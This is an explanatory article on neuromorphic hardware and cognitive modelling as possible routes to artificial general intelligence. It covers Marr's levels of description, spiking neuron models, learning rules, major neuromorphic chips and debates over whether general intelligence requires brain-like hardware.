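# Neuromorphic computing and cognitive modelling as routes to artificial general intelligence

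## Copying the brain, copying the mind, and the three levels of description

Two research traditions take human beings as the pattern for intelligent machines: neuromorphic computing, which roughly speaking copies the brain, and cognitive modelling, which copies the mind. Neuromorphic engineers build chips whose circuits imitate features of neural tissue, such as the brief electrical pulses (spikes) that neurons exchange, or the way the brain keeps memory and computation in the same place. Cognitive modellers develop theories of how people perceive, remember, reason and learn, express them as computer programs or equations, and test them against human behaviour. Some researchers in each tradition hope their work will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can learn and perform roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can.

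### What counts as general intelligence

In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing the term "artificial general intelligence" around 2007, to contrast with "narrow" AI that can do only a few things, such as playing chess. The threshold for AGI is unclear, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight rival definitions. Some concern work. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", while researchers surveying experts often ask about machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. A stricter version compares the machine with the best human professionals. Other definitions depend on whether a system can form and pursue its own goals, automate AI research, or change society as much as the Industrial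 Revolution did.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the sense given above. It defines an AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, weighted equally, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test scores. Among older models, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but none for storing new long-term memories, which shows that a system can know a great deal and still fall short of AGI because it does not go on learning.

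The percentages are less firm than they look. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how much weight to give each ability and how to combine the scores. The choice of definition also matters for the two routes, because tests made for people reward a machine for having a humanlike profile of abilities. That suits anyone who proposes to copy people, while an economic definition leaves open how the machine is built.

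### Marr's cash register

The usual account of what each tradition copies comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that completely understanding an information-processing machine requires being able to describe it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

A description at the computational level states what problem a machine solves and why that is the right problem. Marr uses the example of a cash register, and explains why it adds prices rather than multiplying them by looking at what shoppers expect. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with a loaf costs the same as the loaf (the rule for zero, a + 0 = a). The order in which goods reach the cashier does not change the bill (commutativity, a + b = b + a), and neither does sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately (associativity, (a + b) + c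 = a + (b + c)). Returning an item for a refund brings the total back to zero (inverses, a + (−a) = 0). Marr concludes that these rules define addition. They do not quite do so, because a register whose total rolled over to zero at a thousand dollars would also obey all four. Even with that correction, Marr's approach still works out the operation from the demands of the task, without referring to digits or machinery.

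The algorithmic level covers the representations and the steps. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary or as XXXVII, and the choice affects how easy operations are, with multiplication much easier in the first two notations than in the third. With decimal digits, the register can use the method children learn. To add 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, for a total of 85.

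The last level is implementation, the physical parts that carry out the steps. In a mechanical register, cogs turn, and a wheel that passes nine pushes its neighbour on by one. In an electronic register, transistors switch. A child with a pencil may be following the same algorithm as either machine. Marr also describes a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden building set for children. It played tic-tac-toe by the standard algorithm and could not lose.

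Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". An algorithm has to suit its hardware to some extent. A brain has about ten thousand connections per nerve cell because its wiring can grow in three dimensions, while a conventional computer, with its nearly flat wiring, has roughly one per logic gate. Engineers therefore often use algorithms that do one step at a time what a brain could do all at once. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how loose the coupling is, but they share Marr's vocabulary.

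### Where the two routes start

Neuromorphic computing starts at the implementation level. *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), by the engineer Carver Mead, describes letting the physics of the device determine the elementary operations, then finding a representation that takes advantage of them. For example, when two wires meet, their currents sum, so the junction adds them without any transistors. Mead estimated that a digital chip of the time switched about 10,000 transistors per operation. He saw the nervous system as a guide to combining efficient physical operations into whole systems, and estimated that the brain used about a billion times less energy per operation than the digital technology of 1990.

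Cognitive modellers start with the mind's abilities. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, describe cognitive science as working from the top down, breaking a complex ability into component computations without having to make sense of brain data. Their example of success is the Bayesian model, which combines prior knowledge with sensory evidence in the statistically best way. Such a model can be purely computational, meaning that it gives the best answer to a problem without specifying how anyone reaches it.

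Other cognitive models do specify the steps, and researchers can test those against behaviour too, because two algorithms for the same problem tend to fail in different ways under difficult conditions. Experiments on human vision showed that Marr and Tomaso Poggio's first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes was not the one the brain uses. They wrote another that fitted the evidence better, without changing their computational theory.

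The word "neuromorphic" has broadened since Mead used it for circuits that compute with the physics of the transistor. Indiveri (2021), in *Introducing "Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering"*, describes how researchers extended the term to digital chips and ordinary processors that simulate spiking networks, to memory devices that behave somewhat like synapses, and eventually to algorithms. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, accept this broader meaning and define the field as a brain-inspired approach to both hardware and algorithm design.

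Chakrabartty, Thakur and Andreou (2026), in *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?*, think that the field has no real definition. They invoke Marr to argue that a computing principle must hold whatever the machine is made of, so "uses memristors" describes an implementation, not an essence. The essence they propose is a thermodynamic principle, in which the machine represents a problem as an energy function and lets physical dynamics and noise settle towards an answer. This is more a proposal for the field than a description of it, since by their own account most current platforms do not work that way. A plainer definition based on hardware is more useful for comparing routes to AGI, because it separates questions about chips from questions about algorithms. In this sense, neuromorphic hardware means chips whose circuits imitate features of neural tissue. Conventional hardware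 means clocked digital processors: the CPUs in ordinary computers, and the GPUs and TPUs that perform most AI computation.

### Deep learning, borrowed algorithms and whole brain emulation

Deep learning differs from both routes, though it is easy to confuse with them. A deep network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to improve the output. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that such networks are inspired by brains but leave out basic features of neurons, such as spikes. A deep network running on a GPU uses no neuromorphic hardware. It is not automatically a cognitive model either, because its builders usually want it to do a task well and do not care whether it makes the mistakes a person would. A psychologist can use one as a cognitive model by testing it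 against human behaviour.

Some algorithms draw on neuroscience more specifically. Convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying the same small filters all over a picture, descend from a design that Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on the visual cortex. They run well on ordinary chips, so using an algorithm derived from the brain does not require brain-like hardware. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies Marr's scheme to these networks and treats the choice between a CPU and one or more GPUs as an implementation question, separate from the algorithm. It also counts software at the implementation level, which stretches Marr's idea of a physical machine.

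Whole brain emulation is more ambitious than either neuromorphic computing or cognitive modelling. It means copying one particular brain in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. A neuromorphic engineer can copy some general features of neural tissue and ignore the rest, but an emulation has to preserve everything that makes that brain behave as it does, including its memories. But emulation could in principle succeed without any theory of what the brain computes. The copy might run on neuromorphic chips or on a conventional supercomputer.

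### Three hard cases

In a spiking neural network simulated on a GPU, the units accumulate input over time and send a pulse when they cross a threshold, much as neurons do, while the chip does ordinary clocked arithmetic. Many people would call this neuromorphic, as Indiveri's account of the word shows, but it is not neuromorphic in the hardware sense because only the software imitates neurons. An early version of Marr's scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), fits this case fairly well. It had four levels, including one for the mechanisms that an algorithm uses and another for the hardware that realises them. The simulated network resembles neurons at the level of mechanisms but not at the level of hardware.

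A transformer on a neuromorphic chip would be the reverse case. The transformer is the network design behind today's large language models, and it was not made to resemble neural tissue. *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (2017) notes that "neuromorphic" had by then come to cover artificial neural networks on any machine that departs from the von Neumann design, in which data move between a processor and a separate memory. By that definition, the whole system is neuromorphic. But if the transformer gives the same outputs as it would on a GPU, the chip has not changed what the system can do, though it may have made the system cheaper to run. The claim that general intelligence cannot be reached without brain-like hardware (the capability claim) therefore needs a separate argument from the claim that such hardware would make general intelligence much cheaper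 to run or train (the cost claim).

Digital chips designed to simulate spiking neurons are harder to classify. Chakrabartty and colleagues distinguish "emulation", in which digital logic reproduces neural dynamics, from "realization", in which the physics of the material does the computing. (Their "emulation" does not mean copying a particular brain.) They class most current platforms, including the largest, as emulators. Mead's original meaning of "neuromorphic" would exclude these chips. The hardware sense includes them if their circuits have a brain-like layout, with memory beside many small units that send messages only when they fire. Some machines will be borderline. SpiNNaker, for example, uses a very large number of processor cores to simulate spiking neurons in real time, and whether its circuits imitate neural tissue or merely suit the simulation of it is partly a matter of judgment.

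### Origins

Mead coined "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s at the California Institute of Technology, where Misha Mahowald built a silicon retina that, like the eye, compares the light at each point with the average around it. *Is my Neural Network Neuromorphic?* (2020) describes a decline in interest around 2010, possibly because large analog designs were hard to make robust and programmable, and then a revival under the word's wider meaning. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon largely started cognitive modelling. From the 1950s they wrote programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and compared the programs' steps with what people said while thinking aloud. In 1973, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas recount, Newell complained that psychologists were playing twenty questions with nature by testing one small hypothesis at a time, and said they also needed complete models that could perform the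 tasks. A two-part survey from 2010 divided the field in much the same way as the two routes. De Garis, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part I*, covered large-scale brain simulations, including those run on conventional computers. Goertzel, Lian and colleagues (2010), in *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part II*, covered cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of memories, modules and processing rules meant to underlie all of a mind's tasks. Part II held that neuroscience could not yet connect these architectures thoroughly with brain simulations, and that nobody could yet tell whether copying the brain's architecture would be enough to reproduce even roughly what the brain does.

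### The position in December 2026

The leading AI systems of December 2026, among them OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable, came from neither route in its pure form. They are large deep networks trained on conventional hardware. Their units derive distantly from models of the neuron, and they learned a good deal about human thought from human writing. But their chips do not reproduce neural circuits, and their developers did not build them around a tested theory of how people remember or reason. Whether they count as AGI depends on the definition. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, says that they qualify by a standard it had published 13 months earlier, while Todd judges current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI". Advocates of either route now have to explain what copying the brain or the mind more closely would add.

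## How neuromorphic hardware computes

Most neuromorphic machines run spiking neural networks. The chips do this in quite different ways, but nearly all are based on a similar simplified model of a neuron.

### The spiking neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron keeps track of one main quantity, the voltage V across the neuron's membrane. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, give an equation for it that amounts to:

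τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V_rest is the voltage when there is no input, I is the input current and R is the membrane's resistance, so the product RI (the drive) is a voltage. The leak term, −(V − V_rest), pulls V back towards V_rest. The time constant τ sets how quickly V responds. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V drops back to V_rest.

Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the drive is a steady 20 millivolts and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. If the neuron never fired, V would follow the curve V − V_rest = 20(1 − e^(−t/20)) and level off at 20 millivolts above rest. V reaches the threshold when e^(−t/20) = 5/20, so the first spike comes after 20 ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds. V then resets and climbs again, which gives about 36 spikes a second. (Real neurons also have a refractory period, a short time after each spike when they cannot fire, which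 would lower the rate a little.) With a drive of 30 millivolts, the climb takes about 14 milliseconds and the rate doubles to 72 spikes a second. With a drive of 15 millivolts or less, the neuron never fires.

The leak also makes the effect of each input fade. If a brief input raises V without causing a spike, only 37 percent of the rise remains after 20 milliseconds. Several inputs can therefore make the neuron fire if they arrive together, but not if they are spread out.

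In a network, the input current comes from other neurons' spikes. Each connection, or synapse, has a weight, and each spike arriving there adds a pulse of current proportional to that weight. Negative weights push V down. Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable AI*, compare two common ways for spikes to carry a number. In a rate code, a larger number means more spikes, which is robust but requires many spikes. In a timing code, the number might set how soon the first spike comes. This needs very few spikes, but a little noise can change the number they carry.

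Biologists have much more detailed models. The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses four equations to track how ions move across the membrane, and Ma, Jin and colleagues (2023) note in *Darwin3* that it takes a great deal of computation. Chip designers usually settle for the leaky neuron or a slightly more detailed model.

### Events, memory and sparse activity

A digital chip solves the equation in small time steps. With a step of one millisecond and a τ of 20 milliseconds, it multiplies each neuron's distance from rest by about 0.95, adds the new input and compares the result with the threshold.

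*A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026) describes how Intel's research chip Loihi 2 computes. The chip consists mainly of small cores, each of which stores its neurons' voltages and the weights of their incoming connections. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message across a mesh of links. Routers pass the message horizontally and then vertically. The receiving core looks up the relevant weights and adds them to the target neurons' totals. If a neuron doesn't fire, no message is sent and no weights need to be looked up. Engineers call this event-driven operation.

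Communication on neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 and Darwin3 is event-driven, but much of the computation follows time steps. Messages on Loihi 2 travel without a common clock, but the cores wait for one another at the end of every time step so that none gets ahead. On Darwin3, a chip from Zhejiang University, a spike triggers the weight lookup, but each new time step triggers an update of every neuron, including those that have received no input.

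Keeping the weights inside the cores is probably a bigger departure from conventional hardware than the spikes are. An ordinary processor fetches most of a large network's weights from separate memory chips. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy for fetching 64 bits this way at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. A core that stores its own weights avoids this fetch, but fast on-chip memory takes up much more room per bit, which limits how many weights a chip can hold. Loihi 2 holds 120 million synapses, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip*, so a network with ten billion weights would need more than 80 chips.

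Sparse activity, meaning that few neurons fire at any moment, is the other hoped-for saving. If each of 1,000 neurons in one layer connects to all 1,000 in the next, an ordinary network does a million multiplications and additions between the two layers. If only 5 percent of the neurons in a spiking network fire in a time step, the chip does 50,000 additions and no multiplications, because a spike is either there or not. But the spiking network may need many time steps to give an answer, while the ordinary network needs one pass. After 20 steps, the spiking network has also done a million additions. Fono and colleagues show that the saving depends on both few spikes and few time steps.

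### Analogue circuits and memristors

The equation for the leaky neuron also describes a simple electrical circuit with a capacitor and a resistor. An analogue chip can therefore let charge build up on a real capacitor and leak away, instead of multiplying by 0.95 a thousand times a second. This is Mead's original idea of computing with the physics of the device.

Analogue circuits can be very small and use little energy, but no two manufactured transistors are quite alike, so neurons with the same design behave differently. Their behaviour also shifts with temperature. A digital chip produces the same output every time it gets the same input, and engineers can test it with standard tools. Of the 14 neuromorphic chips compared by Ma and colleagues, 11 are entirely digital. The other three use analogue neurons but send the spikes between them digitally, because a flat chip has no room for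 a separate wire for every connection.

A memristor is a device whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through it. It keeps that resistance when the power is off, so it can store a weight. Engineers arrange memristors in a grid, with one at each crossing of a horizontal and a vertical wire. When a horizontal wire carries a voltage, the current through each memristor on it equals the voltage times the memristor's conductance (the inverse of resistance), and the currents add up in each vertical wire. For example, 0.2 volts across 10 microsiemens gives 2 microamps, and 0.1 volts across 30 microsiemens gives 3 microamps, so the vertical wire they share carries 5 microamps. The whole grid multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step, without moving the weights.

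Memristors can multiply inputs by weights and sum the results, which is the main operation in both spiking and ordinary neural networks, so they are attractive well beyond neuromorphic computing. However, their conductances vary and drift, and converting signals between analogue and digital form offsets some of the efficiency gain. None of the large machines described later in this section relies on memristors.

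### Learning from spike timing

A synapse in the brain cannot consult an error measured somewhere else in the network unless some signal brings it there. It has direct access only to what happens at its own two ends. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a learning rule that respects this limit. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. In its basic form, the rule changes the weight w by

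Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ e^(−|Δt|/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The constants A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how close together the spikes must be to have much effect. If the sender fires just before the receiver, it may have helped cause the receiver's spike, and the connection gets stronger. If it fires just after, it cannot have helped, and the connection gets weaker. With A₊ at 0.01 and τ₊ at 20 milliseconds, the connection gains 0.006 in weight when the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, but only 0.0005 when it fires 60 milliseconds before.

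A chip can track spike timing without storing every spike time. In the version Ma and colleagues built into Darwin3, each side of the synapse has a trace, a number that jumps when its neuron fires and then decays exponentially. When the receiver fires, the chip increases the weight in proportion to the sender's trace. When the sender fires, it reduces the weight in proportion to the receiver's trace. The same circuit can multiply these changes by a reward signal, so the network strengthens connections that led to a good result.

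The plain rule reinforces whatever makes the receiver fire, whether or not it is useful. Adding a reward helps, but a single reward gives little information about what a synapse deep inside a large network contributed. Ma and colleagues used the reward version to teach Darwin3 to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 96.0 percent accuracy. The chip reached 99.1 percent on the same task with a network that they had trained conventionally and then converted to spikes. The two networks had different designs, so the learning rule may not account for the whole gap. But digits are an easy test, and Fono and colleagues also report that methods borrowed from ordinary networks currently give the best results, at least when training is done on conventional digital hardware.

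### Training with gradients

Ordinary deep networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how much a tiny change in each weight would alter the network's error, then nudges the weight in the direction that reduces the error. For weights in early layers, it uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and multiplies together the slopes of all the steps in between. This requires each unit's output to change smoothly with its input.

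A spiking neuron's output jumps from no spike to a spike when its voltage reaches a threshold. If the voltage peaks at 14 millivolts and the threshold is 15, raising all the input weights by 1 percent takes the peak to only 14.14. The output does not change, so its slope with respect to the weights is zero. Raising the weights by 8 percent would take the peak to 15.12 and produce a spike, but this cannot be predicted from the slope. At the threshold itself, the slope is undefined. Because backpropagation multiplies slopes together, zero slopes at the spiking step remove the learning signal for every earlier layer.

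Surrogate gradients get round the problem by treating the jump as a smooth curve when the training program works backwards through the network, and using the slope of that curve. The neurons still spike as usual when the network runs forwards. One popular curve has a slope of 1/(1 + |x|)², where x is the distance between the voltage and the threshold in suitable units. The slope is 1 at the threshold, a quarter one unit away and a hundredth nine units away, so neurons that nearly fired, or only just did, get most of the adjustment. Neftci and colleagues found that researchers had succeeded with quite different curves, so the exact shape does not seem to matter much.

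The method has two limitations. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the surrogate carries the error back to earlier layers even when neurons are silent, but a weight still changes only if spikes arrive through it. Training also requires a lot of memory. A neuron's voltage depends on its past, so the training program has to work back through time as well as through the layers, and it must store every neuron's state at every step. This suits a GPU much better than a chip whose cores can access only their own small memories.

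Researchers have looked for compromises between the two kinds of learning. Neftci and colleagues describe SuperSpike, which updates a weight using the sender's recent activity, the surrogate slope at the receiver and an error signal. A synapse can compute this update while the network runs, without a stored history. In a network with hidden layers, however, the exact calculation needs information from elsewhere in the network, so SuperSpike can only approximate it.

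Conversion avoids training a spiking network. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of learning rules for spiking networks, describes the usual procedure. Engineers train an ordinary network of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They then replace each unit with a spiking neuron and rescale the weights and thresholds to keep firing rates in a workable range. The spiking neuron often has no leak, and after a spike its voltage drops by the height of the threshold rather than returning to rest, so any voltage above the threshold carries over.

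For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1 that receives 0.37 in every time step can represent a unit whose output should be 0.37. Its voltage rises to 0.37, 0.74 and then 1.11, when it fires and keeps the remaining 0.11. After 10 steps it has fired 3 times, a rate of 0.30, with 0.70 left over. After 100 steps it has fired 37 times, a rate of exactly 0.37. A negative input never produces a spike, which matches the ReLU's output of zero. *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (2026) derives the general result that the error is the change in the neuron's voltage over the run divided by the number of time steps, so it shrinks as the run gets longer.

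Greater accuracy therefore takes more time steps, which reduce the energy savings expected from spikes. Real networks also have errors that the example leaves out, because spikes from earlier layers arrive unevenly. Researchers have reduced both problems, and *Temporal Predictive Coding for Training-Free ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (2026) cites methods that convert even transformers without retraining them. Conversion is slightly awkward for the neuromorphic route to general intelligence, since a converted network got its abilities from ordinary training on conventional hardware.

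### The main machines

Neurogrid, which Kwabena Boahen's group built at Stanford University, is the closest of the large machines to Mead's original vision. It has 16 chips, each with 65,536 analogue neurons, or about a million in all, and does not learn on the chip. It copies the continuous electrical behaviour of neurons and runs at the same speed as the brain, because the group designed it to simulate brain tissue for neuroscientists.

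TrueNorth (2014) also has about a million neurons, but IBM fitted them on one digital chip. It came out of SyNAPSE, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop electronics approaching the brain's scale and efficiency. Like the brain, the chip is divided into many small units with their own memory. Each of its 4,096 cores has 256 input lines that cross 256 neurons, and one bit at each crossing records whether the line and neuron connect. This design is efficient but inflexible, because a neuron can have at most 256 inputs, compared with roughly ten thousand in the brain, and the chip cannot learn, so engineers have to train a network elsewhere and load it.

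The designers of SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, concentrated on how neurons communicate. The neurons are software running on ordinary ARM processor cores of the kind found in phones, with 18 cores to a chip and more than a million in the largest machine. A special network connects the cores. A neuron's spike goes to many destinations at once, so SpiNNaker sends a tiny packet containing little more than the sender's address, and routers copy it wherever the path branches. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 152 cores, which can simulate more than 150,000 neurons per chip in steps of one millisecond. Researchers can try any neuron model or learning rule they can program. SpiNNaker2 also has circuits for multiplying matrices, which serve ordinary deep networks.

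Intel's Loihi chips are less flexible than SpiNNaker but have circuits specially made for spiking networks, including programmable learning rules. The first Loihi sent spikes that were either on or off, roughly as neurons do. Loihi 2 can attach a whole number to each spike, which is less like biology but lets the chip run ordinary networks more easily. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel says the machine has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, uses at most 2,600 watts, and can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. Loihi 2 is still a research chip. Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one,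 so a mass-market version does not seem close.

Darwin Monkey, also known as Wukong, has more than 2 billion neurons across 15 servers with 64 Darwin3 chips each, and typically uses 2,000 watts, according to Zhejiang University's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025). insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports over 100 billion synapses. Like Loihi 2, Darwin3 has programmable neurons and can learn on the chip. The university compares the neuron count to a macaque's, but a macaque has about 6 billion neurons.

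Neuron counts also make these machines sound more brain-like than they are. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, roughly a hundredth of the brain's figure or less. By Fono and colleagues' round numbers for the human brain (100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses), Hala Point has about 1 percent of the neurons but only 0.13 percent of the synapses. A network stores most of what it has learned in its synapses, so the synapse count is more relevant to intelligence. Even with enough neurons and synapses, someone would still have to find the right weights.

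*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) distinguishes purely spiking platforms from hybrids that also run ordinary neural networks. The best-known hybrid is Tianjic, a chip that researchers at Tsinghua University presented in 2019 as a step towards AGI. Its cores can run either kind of network and exchange signals with each other. The researchers used one chip to control a riderless bicycle, with different networks handling balance, obstacles and spoken commands at the same time.

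IBM's NorthPole (2023), from the group that built TrueNorth, runs ordinary trained networks using low-precision arithmetic rather than spikes. It keeps the weights and intermediate results in memory spread among its 256 cores. It still counts as neuromorphic if placing memory beside computation is enough. Its designers kept this brain-like layout without using spikes, which suggests that they did not think spikes were essential to the benefits they wanted.

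## Whether general intelligence needs brain-like hardware

According to the capability claim, nobody can build AGI without brain-like hardware. Few researchers put it so bluntly. The usual argument is more modest:

1. The human brain is the only proven general intelligence.
2. Its abilities depend on its physical organisation.
3. Engineers can copy that organisation before anyone understands it.
4. Copying it is therefore the surest way to AGI.

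Even if this argument succeeds, it does not establish the capability claim, because the surest route to general intelligence may not be the only one. The claim would be true only if the brain's abilities depended so closely on its physical organisation that no other kind of machine could reproduce them.

### The case for copying the brain

One version of the argument, called "imitationalism", holds that AI researchers should imitate the brain rather than intelligence. Most AI research assumes that people must understand the principles of intelligence before they can build it. That may work for calculation, logic or the game of Go, but understanding how the brain produces intelligence is one of the hardest problems there is, and imitationalists think it unwise to wait for a solution. They would instead build a "neurocomputer" out of neuromorphic devices that behave like neurons, synapses and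 the other essential parts of neural tissue. It would have sensors and a body, and would acquire intelligence through training. Imitationalists say engineers have often built things before understanding the principles behind them, and give the first aeroplane as an example.

A related proposal, for "neuromorphic cognitive learning systems", is based on the criticism that deep networks need huge datasets, cannot cope with anything really new, and have no awareness of what their information means. Animals learn quickly and on their own in changing surroundings, so a close imitation of their brains should do the same. Part of the criticism is out of date, since language models now routinely answer questions and write programs unlike any in their training data. They still need far more text than a child ever hears, but a better learning algorithm might fix that, so the criticism is not by itself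 a reason to use a different chip.

Indiveri argues in Physics World's *Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI* (2022) that general intelligence might need brain-like hardware because the brain makes "no distinction between an abstract algorithm and the computing substrate". He says engineers should therefore design the two together. In *Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2025), van Gerven makes a similar argument, expecting intelligent behaviour to emerge from the dynamics of physical materials, with noise helping the system to learn. James, in *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* (2020), objects that engineers treat AI chips only as accelerators when the chip should be the "primary building block for general intelligence". But James's reason is that software alone cannot make AGI compact and energy-efficient enough, which is more about practicality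 than about what intelligence requires.

The idea also has some official support in China. *China AI Brain Research*, by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes a national effort to combine AI with brain science. Some of the scientists involved believe the effort may eventually lead to AGI, but CSET found no sign that a breakthrough was imminent.

### What a single example can prove

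Brains show that general intelligence is physically possible. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, calls humans and animals "proofs by existence". Such a proof shows that everything in a brain, taken together, is enough for general intelligence, but not which parts are necessary. Humans also have childhoods, need sleep and use glucose for energy, and their existence does not show that general intelligence requires any of these.

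People who start from the brain disagree about what to copy. *Position* (2026) proposes copying the role of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of facts and events. Like the imitationalists, it calls the brain the only successful natural example of the abilities that AGI needs, but it holds that those abilities come from computational operations and not from any specific material. Fellous and colleagues instead hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment, meaning a continuous exchange with an environment through senses and actions. Their definition includes simulated bodies in simulated worlds, so general intelligence could require embodiment without requiring neuromorphic chips.

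### Whether the substrate limits what a machine can compute

A conventional computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that an algorithm can describe. This property, called universality, covers the simulation of spiking neurons. For example, under the exact equation, the leaky neuron from the previous section, with its steady drive of 20 millivolts, first spikes at 27.726 milliseconds. A program can approximate this by updating the voltage once a millisecond, each time moving it a twentieth of the remaining distance to 20 millivolts. The simulated neuron fires at 28 milliseconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and proportionally smaller moves, it fires at 27.7 milliseconds, and with steps of 0.01 it fires at 27.72. Greater precision takes more arithmetic, but the error can be made as small as required.

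In a large network, tiny errors may grow until the simulated spikes no longer match the original ones. But real neurons are noisy too. The same face never produces exactly the same spikes twice, and people still recognise it. A simulation therefore doesn't need to match every spike, as long as it reproduces what stays consistent despite the noise.

Applying this to minds requires the further assumption that the same mental ability can exist in different physical materials, just as cogs and transistors can both add up a shopping bill. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Simulating a process can produce its real result when that result is information. A simulated calculator gives real answers, and translating a letter or planning a route is similar. The objection that simulating a thing is different from doing it, as with a simulated storm that produces no real rain, therefore has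 less force for these tasks. A definition of AGI based on tasks leaves open the separate question of whether a simulated brain would be conscious.

Fellous and colleagues similarly suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. This distinction matters to the capability claim only if it affects what a system can do. In the same report, they also accept that intelligence "can be abstracted to various material substrates".

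If universality and multiple realisability both hold, brain-like hardware can affect the speed and cost of general intelligence but is not necessary for it. Advocates of brain-like hardware have three main replies.

### The reply from analogue dynamics

The brain is not a digital machine, and some advocates think this lets it compute things that digital machines cannot. The book *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems* connects neuromorphic computing with analogue computing, which it says "theoretically overcomes the limits of digital Turing computability". The theory is sound for an ideal machine. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so a machine that stored and manipulated exact real numbers could solve problems that no digital computer can.

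No physical machine is likely to work like that, as Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain. In 1941 Claude Shannon described an idealised analogue computer made of constants, adders, multipliers and integrators. The signals it produces are solutions of equations of the form

y′ = p(y)

where y is a list of changing quantities, y′ is their rate of change and p is a list of polynomials. (The leaky neuron is a simple example between spikes, if its drive is steady.) Mathematicians later proved that, when such a machine can take its time to converge on an answer, it computes exactly the same functions as a digital computer. The extra powers of the ideal machine vanish as soon as its results have to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances. To rescue the argument, an advocate would have to show that the brain somehow relies on unlimited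 precision, and a warm, noisy organ is an unpromising place to look for it.

Analogue machines might still be enormously faster than digital ones, but a fair comparison is difficult because an engineer can speed up any analogue circuit by making its integrators run faster. *Polynomial Time corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016) avoids this problem by measuring the length of the curve that the solution traces, which stays the same at any speed. By that measure, analogue and digital machines can efficiently solve the same problems, where "efficiently" means that the effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This rules out an exponential advantage, but one machine could still be a thousand times slower than the other, which leaves plenty of room to argue that one is more practical.

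The analogue reply also counts against most neuromorphic hardware. Loihi 2, Darwin3 and SpiNNaker are digital, so if general intelligence required analogue dynamics, they would be no better suited to it than a GPU.

### The replies from real time and from search

Another reply is that intelligence has to keep up with the world. A simulation that takes an hour to compute one second of brain activity is too slow to catch a ball. Alexander Ororbia, in a statement for the workshop report, goes further and argues for "mortal computation", in which a system's calculations are inseparable from the body that performs them and from its need to stay in existence. An advocate of the capability claim would have to name a cognitive task that requires faster responses than any feasible conventional machine could give. Controlling a quick, agile body might conceivably qualify, but proving a theorem or drafting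 a contract seems much less likely to, because an answer within a minute is soon enough.

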